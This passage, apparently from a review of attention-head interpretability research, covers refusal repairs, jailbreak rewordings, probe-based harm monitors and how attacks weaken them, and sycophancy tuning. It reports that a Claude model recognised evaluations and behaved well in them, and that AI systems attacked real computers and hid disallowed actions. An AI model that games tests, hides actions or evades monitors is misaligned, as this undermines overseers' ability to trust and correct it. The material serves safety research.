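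Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning differently, as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and 500th token of a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. Both groups of heads therefore matter for at least one of the two behaviours called in-context learning, and much of the apparent disagreement came from using the same name for both.

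The comparison is somewhat biased towards function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on similar tasks, though not the ones used in the test, whereas they chose induction heads only for where they attend. Excluding the heads with the largest causal scores also probably makes the remaining induction heads look weak. The safest conclusion is that attending like an induction head isn't enough to make a head important for learning from examples.

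A head's role can also change during training. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had begun as induction heads and lost much of their induction score as their causal score rose. Yin and Steinhardt think the new role replaced the old one in these heads. The heads might instead have kept both roles, with the new one diluting the attention that the induction score measures. Dilution seems less likely, because the score is measured on random tokens, where there is no task to draw the head's attention elsewhere.

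### Four separate tests

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether a head that passes the usual tests also carries a computation that works in another prompt. The study applies four tests:

- *Necessity*: removing the head damages the behaviour.
- *Decodability*: a simple classifier can read the task from the head's output.
- *Same-prompt repair*: after the head is removed, restoring its own normal output undoes the damage.
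- *Cross-prompt transfer*: moving the head's output into a different prompt moves the computation with it.

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times, and on a set of factual questions. To find necessary heads, Quirke zeroed each head and measured how far the right answer's log-probability fell, favouring heads whose removal hurt one kind of question more than any other. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type, this search found five heads whose removal was clearly selective.

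Time arithmetic in Qwen looked like a promising case. The task is to give the time some hours before or after a stated time. Removing the five selected heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. The leading head was needed while the model processed the question. Restoring its output at the prompt positions reversed 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with only 6% at the answer positions.

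To test whether this head signals addition or subtraction, Quirke inserted its output from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209 nats. But the corresponding rise was 1.338 nats when the inserted output came from a question that asked for the same operation as the target. The log-probability of nonsensical answers rose too. The patch had carried over general information about the other question, but nothing specific to addition.

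This is less surprising because the head is in Qwen's first layer, where a head can read only the original token vectors. Moving its output at every prompt position may do little more than mix in the words of the other question.

In Mistral, the leading head for comparisons failed in the same way, because the controls changed the answers about as much as the head did. Other heads either had almost no effect when moved or made the other question's answer less likely. The table lists the Qwen head and three of these heads.

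| Model and questions | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in the other question's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

In total, Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, with repair at the prompt positions, but none of them passed the fourth. Without the controls, the Qwen result would have looked like a transfer of addition.

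### What a failed transfer leaves open

Quirke completed the full transfer test, with all its controls, on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Each question type had 25 items, and most of the transfer results have no formal error bars.

A negative result is also weak evidence unless the test can detect a portable state when one exists. Quirke tried two positive controls. In Qwen, adding a function vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison. The head transfers resemble this second, harder case, because the target question already specifies the task.

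The other control used tiny transformers trained to add and subtract. One of the three developed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream. Changing that signal raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random change. The other two never formed a strong signal, so the method couldn't be tested on them. The intervention can therefore override an instruction in principle, but neither control shows that it would detect a signal carried by a single head in a full-sized model.

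Even a perfectly sensitive transfer test would rule out only one kind of role, in which a head's output determines which operation the rest of the model performs. Other heads perform an operation themselves and output the result. If we moved an induction head's output into another prompt, for example, it would carry the token the head had copied, but it wouldn't make the model continue the repeated patterns in the second prompt. The head would fail the test even though its role is one of the best understood in the field.

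A head's role can also be real but limited to certain contexts. Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors had strong effects in their own format and sometimes the wrong effect in another. Similarly, a refusal head might write a danger signal that later layers use only at the end of a user's message. Moving that signal into a news article could have no effect, but the head could still explain refusals in chat. That result would limit the claim to chats, and anyone relying on the head elsewhere would have to test it there.

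Finally, several heads may carry the instruction together, so that moving only one has no visible effect.

### The same heads under a different task

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, found evidence for this last possibility. Their prompts listed three facts about which points in a network are connected, then asked about either fact 1 or fact 2. They took the average difference between the two instructions' activations in an early part of the residual stream and added it to prompts that asked about the other fact, at the instruction's position and every later position. In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the model switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the answers differed. Random edits never changed the answer.

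So a task signal can override a written instruction in a full-sized model. This is consistent with Quirke's results because the edit changed the whole residual stream at many positions. When Mohapatra and Bassett undid the edit's effect on one later head at a time, the original answer recovered only 0.6% to 1.6% of what it had lost. The instructions also differed by a single digit, so the edit may have effectively rewritten that digit inside the model.

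Their more important result for explaining heads is that the edit changed which fact those later heads responded to. For each fact, the researchers measured how much a head's output changed when the fact changed, and divided that by the total for all three facts. After the edit, fact 2's share rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in two Gemma heads, and by 69 and 92 points in two Qwen heads. Someone who had studied only the first question would have described these heads as responding to fact 1. The description "responds to the fact the question is about" fits both cases, so the heads' role may not have changed.

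The effect of a head's output can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Mohapatra and Bassett asked versions of the two models fine-tuned for such problems whether two connections were both present, and made the same change to one head's output with and without the second connection. When the second connection was present, so that the first could affect the answer, the squared response of a later head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. Wang's cancellers, which oppose the right answer on one task and support it on another, are a more extreme case. A complete description of a head's role therefore has to include which later components use its output and under what conditions.

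### Replacing heads with programs

A precise description of a head should make it possible to predict the head's behaviour on new text. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, turned this into a direct test. They showed a language model examples of a head's attention and asked it to write a short Python program that predicts the attention weights from the text alone. They then scored the program on new text by comparing its predictions $\hat{A}$ with the real weights $A$:

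$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match. The toy refusal head has weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so a program that puts all the attention on "poison" scores 0.79 divided by 1.22, or about 0.65.

They also ran the models with programs in place of the heads' own attention patterns, replacing the best-matched heads first. On simple children's stories, replacing a quarter of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the matched programs also raised perplexity less than zeroing the same heads did. In TinyLlama, the two methods gave similar results until about a quarter of the heads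 had been replaced, probably because the first heads replaced attend mostly to a default token and contribute very little.

Scores were higher in larger models. Hayes and colleagues suggest that each head has a narrower role when a model has more heads, whereas the review claims that heads become more polysemantic as models grow. Neither claim is well established. The scores could also have risen because larger models have more heads that attend to a default token.

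The programs explain the heads less completely than the results might suggest. They replace only a head's attention pattern, and the original OV circuit still determines what the head writes. For nearly every head in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head, so many of the programs must be fairly generic. A generic program can get a high score while missing the behaviour that matters. Suppose a head attends to the first token at 95 of 100 positions and to a harmful phrase at the other 5. A program that always chooses the first token scores 95/105, or 0.90, but would never predict the head's part in a refusal.

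Predicting a model's behaviour from attention patterns doesn't establish a cause either. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found that attention patterns on familiar inputs helped predict which rule a model would follow on new ones, even when those patterns didn't carry out the rule. Putting the program into the model is therefore an important part of Hayes and colleagues' test.

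Balanced sampling can reduce the problem of rare behaviour. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) writes rules for individual features of a head's output in GPT-2 small. It tests each rule on equal numbers of texts where the feature is highly active and texts where it is inactive, so a rule that always predicts "inactive" would be wrong on half of them. For a safety head, a similar test could use equal numbers of prompts on which the head does and doesn't promote refusal, including harmless requests with alarming words and harmful ones without them.

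## Using head-level explanations to repair and monitor models

Engineers can use what researchers learn about a head to repair a fault, by changing the head or the components around it, or to catch the fault as it happens, by monitoring the head while the model runs. Most published repairs have needed only a list of important heads, and one worked without a list, although both uses seem to require knowing what the head does.

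### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues traced facts to early and middle MLP layers, then edited weights in those layers to change what a model says. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit by tracing individual facts through a model's layers, editing the facts at different layers, and comparing the results. Tracing did not help identify the best MLP layer for replacing a fact with a new one. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

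Tracing finds activations that carry a fact on a normal run, but editing weights elsewhere in the model can sometimes change the answer too. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a later component can outweigh an earlier one without altering it.

In the toy refusal example, suppose a rewording removes the danger signal at "poison", so that the head's contribution to the refusal logit falls from 2.25 to −0.11. An engineer could retrain the earlier component that failed to write the signal, or train a late MLP layer to add 2.36 to the refusal logit whenever that wording appears. Both edits restore the refusal on this prompt, but the second might also make the model refuse harmless requests with the same wording. Knowing the cause may therefore help more with avoiding side effects than with fixing the tested prompts.

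A later result supports this view, finding that it was more useful to know what components do than to know only that they affect the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components selected for their effect on the output with edits to components known to look up facts about a subject. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question's format changed, were harder to undo with further training, and had fewer side effects.

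The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a head's role, is much weaker. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that well-optimised edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. Fixing a fault by changing a head is therefore little evidence that the head caused it.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* tries to make refusal less dependent on a few heads. Its researchers ranked heads by how much they wrote along the refusal direction, in either sense, and found that removing the top heads made chat models give more harmful answers. They then trained the models with attention head dropout, which switches off random heads at each training step:

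$$h' = \frac{m}{1-p}\,h$$

Here $p$ is the dropout rate, and $m$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the head's average output the same. At a rate of 0.5, the toy head would contribute 4.5 half the time and nothing the other half, so the model would have to learn to refuse without relying on it.

The training data consisted of 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, each with the original model's own response. The researchers minimised

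$$0.2\,L_{\text{harmful}}(p = 0.5) + 0.8\,L_{\text{harmless}}(p = 0)$$

where each $L$ is the average prediction error on those responses. Dropout was therefore active only while the model practised on harmful instructions.

Before this training, the most effective of four attacks got harmful answers from all four models every time. The table shows the highest success rate of any attack after training, along with two measures of side effects. The harmless requests come from a test set of requests designed to look harmful.

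| Model | Harmful answers after training | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Exam score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.7% | 79.1%, 81.1% | 46.4, 45.6 |
| Llama 3 | 1.3% | 62.6%, 60.2% | 65.0, 63.8 |
| Qwen | 2.0% | 54.3%, 54.2% | 54.2, 53.2 |
| Qwen2 | 21.0% | 14.5%, 13.3% | 69.9, 70.0 |

These are large gains with small side effects. The Qwen2 result is especially useful because that model had the most room to become over-cautious but didn't, although it remained the easiest to attack.

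It is less clear that dropout produced the gains. The main results compare the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on the same examples without dropout. The researchers also had to remove more heads from the trained models to get harmful answers, which they take as evidence that refusal had spread to more heads. But ordinary refusal training might have the same effect by increasing refusal's lead over other answers. If that lead grows from 4 logits to 10, an engineer has to remove more heads to reverse it, even if the same heads still contribute most of it.

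This repair used only the general finding from the earlier analysis that refusal depends on relatively few heads. It applied dropout to every head in every layer, so it didn't use the list of important heads or an account of any head's role. If dropout works as intended, it also makes refusal harder to explain, because it trains heads to back one another up, and ablating one head at a time then understates what each contributes.

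### Repairing one kind of failure

*ASGuard* deals with a narrower fault, in which a model refuses a harmful request but answers it after a small grammatical change. It uses EAP-IG to find one set of circuits for requests that the model answered after the change, and another for requests that the model refused either way. It then keeps the heads that appear only in the first set, between 7 and 11 in each of four models. Every MLP layer appears in both sets, so this comparison can't single out any of them.

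The repair has two further steps. The researchers first learn a vector $s$ that rescales each number in a selected head's output $z$:

$$z' = s \odot z$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in $z$ is multiplied by the matching number in $s$. The method first adjusts $s$ to make the model more likely to refuse the reworded requests, with the model's own weights frozen. It then holds $s$ fixed, trains the rest of the model to refuse, and removes $s$ at the end. This is meant to teach the model a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the normal output of the faulty heads.

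These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including a comparison with ten random heads from outside the circuits.

| Version of the model | Success rate of the rewording | Harmless requests refused | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| Circuit heads zeroed | 29% | 34.7% | 65.2 |
| Circuit heads rescaled | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3 |
| Circuit heads rescaled, then model retrained | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2 |
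| Random heads rescaled | 25% | 43.3% | 67.4 |
| Random heads rescaled, then model retrained | 5% | 89.0% | 68.2 |

*ASGuard* describes the method as minimising over-refusal, but the full repair more than doubled refusals of harmless requests in Llama. In a Qwen model, they rose from 12.9% to 70.5%. The paper's overall score gives this little weight. It averages the fall in the rewording's success rate, in percentage points, with a robustness score

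$$R = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{T - T_0}{100 - T_0} + 1 - \frac{H - H_0}{100 - H_0} + 1 - \frac{|E - E_0|}{E_0}\right)$$

where $T$ is the percentage of toxic requests refused, $H$ is the percentage of harmless requests refused, $E$ is the exam score, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. Suppose a model refused every request of both kinds but kept its exam score. The first term in $R$ would be 1, the two terms for harmless requests would cancel, and the exam terms would add another 1, for an $R$ of 66.7. In Llama, its overall score would be 54.3, higher than the 52.9 for *ASGuard*. The useless model would also score higher in two of the other three models and about the same in the third.

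The random heads are a more informative comparison. Rescaling them lowered the rewording's success rate by 17 points and raised over-refusal by 14. Rescaling the circuit heads lowered the success rate by 29 points but raised over-refusal by 37, so it didn't clearly offer a better trade-off. After retraining, the circuit heads led to much less over-refusal than the random heads, though the rewording succeeded slightly more often. The list of heads therefore seems to have helped, but the evidence comes from a single random set. A fairer test would use many random sets and adjust each repair so that all the repaired models refused the same number of harmless requests.

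The researchers also propose that the heads detect the grammatical feature and signal to later components that the request is innocent. Probes could read the feature from some of the heads, with a top accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that those heads contain information about the feature, but not that they send the proposed signal. Intervening only on the heads that responded most to the feature worked less well than intervening on the whole list, so the proposed role was a worse guide to repair than the circuit analysis.

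After the repair, ten of the eleven Llama heads no longer appeared in the circuit for the failure, though probes could still read the grammatical feature from several of them. These heads may still detect the feature while later components no longer act on it. But the success rates of two unrelated attacks also fell, from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 15%, and only one of the original eleven heads was among those linked to these attacks. A general increase in refusal explains this more simply than the repair of one pathway does.

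It is also unclear whether circuit analysis gives a better list of heads to repair than Sahara, the ablation-based search. *ASGuard* shows which heads the two methods have in common but doesn't measure the overlap. It doesn't test the repair on the heads Sahara selected, which would have compared the methods directly.

### Tuning heads linked to sycophancy

Targeted tuning has also worked on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. They identified a set of components, less than 5% of the total, with a large effect on this behaviour, and trained only those. This reduced sycophancy more than ordinary fine-tuning did, with little or no loss of general ability.

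The method requires a good list of heads, but users of the method don't need to know whether a head detects the user's doubt, lowers the model's confidence, or writes an apology. Knowing this would matter if they expected the repair to cover other kinds of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user lie along distinct directions in a model's activations, and that researchers could change either one without affecting the other. Heads that make a model give in to a challenge may therefore have little to do with flattery.

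Even a detailed account of a head's role may not lead to a better repair. In the harm-pressure case, Anthropic's researchers reduced the refusal feature only in some heads' queries, and this restored no more accuracy than reducing it throughout the model. The narrower change might have had fewer side effects in ordinary use, but the accuracy figures don't measure that.

### Monitoring heads for signs of harm

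A monitor doesn't change the model, so it can rely on weaker evidence than a repair can. A probe on a few heads could score how harmful a request appears, and the developer could review cases where the score is high but the model has started to answer. Researchers reported in 2026 that some heads keep signalling harm even when a model fails to refuse. This fits with Yan and colleagues' finding that harmfulness remained easy to read in Qwen3-4B when the model answered harmful requests. If the 2026 result holds, a monitor could catch some of the harmful requests that a model fails to refuse.

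When choosing a head to monitor, whether it carries the relevant information matters more than how much it affects the model's behavior. A head with no effect on refusal could still be a good place for a probe. It might even be better than a head that promotes refusal, which is likely to be less active in the cases the monitor is meant to catch. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* reports that in Llama 2, the heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction wrote less along it when an attack had disguised the request. A monitor built on those heads could therefore fail on the same attacks that get past refusal.

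The head's role also affects the number of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. It would correctly flag 950 requests and wrongly flag 19,980, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be genuine. If the heads respond to alarming words instead of harmful intent, the false alarms will fall mostly on people with legitimate questions about poisons or weapons. The tests by Chu and colleagues are therefore relevant to monitoring, because they included harmless prompts designed to look harmful.

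A monitor also has to keep working when the developer updates the model. Fine-tuning can change which heads matter, as it did in *ASGuard*, so the developer would need to retest the probe after each update.

Researchers should also compare a probe on individual heads with a simpler probe on the whole residual stream or a whole attention layer. Weng and colleagues found that the combined outputs of attention layers already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Choosing particular heads is worth the effort only if the resulting probe makes fewer errors, especially on unfamiliar prompts.

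### Full explanations or near-term tools

These results are relevant to a disagreement about how interpretability researchers should spend their time. Some want to explain a model's mechanisms as fully as possible. Others want to start with a safety problem and use whatever method solves it, even if much of the model remains unexplained.

One reason to seek a full explanation is to find failures that nobody has thought to test for. Researchers identify a list of heads from known examples of a fault, but a correct account of the mechanism should also predict new examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called working out what models are thinking and how they operate "a task of overriding importance". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring and auditing among the uses of this research, so seeking full explanation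 has practical aims too.

Some researchers have also become more optimistic that full explanation is possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on studying a network's own neurons. Many had concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts and had turned to sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one function and on the minimum activation strength included.

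The essay is mainly about neurons, but it could matter for heads. If neurons are readable as they are, researchers could split an attention score into contributions from pairs of earlier neurons and heads, without the error terms an autoencoder leaves. They would still need to explain the contributions of earlier heads, and there might be too many small terms to read.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a less hopeful conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team reports disappointment with progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own. The obstacles it lists include self-repair, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and the complexity of models that reason at length and use tools. It recommends choosing a measurable task that tracks a real safety goal, trying simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and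 developing complex methods only when those fail.

Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction.

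The example also shows why some explanation is still necessary. Subtracting the direction might have caused bad behaviour directly, in which case the 8% would be weak evidence of how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. This is the same problem as deciding whether an ablation has removed a head's signal or disrupted the model, and it needs similar controls.

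Anthropic, which did much of the work on attribution graphs and attention, has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, explains that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks but has shifted over the past year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

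One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which part of the context led it to act.

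That second kind of work still needs explanations in context, but for particular incidents rather than whole models. An investigator couldn't tell from a list of important heads what in the prompt triggered an attack. The change in priorities is therefore more a decision about which behaviours to explain first and how much detail is enough than a rejection of mechanistic explanation.

Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but argues that researchers should judge it by its results on practical tasks. Two teams repairing a model's refusal behavior could provide a fair test. One would use an account of the heads' roles, and the other would use only a ranked list of heads or ordinary fine-tuning. Both would adjust their repairs until their models refused the same number of harmless requests, then test them on kinds of failure that neither team had seen. Neither attention head dropout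 nor *ASGuard* has been tested this way.
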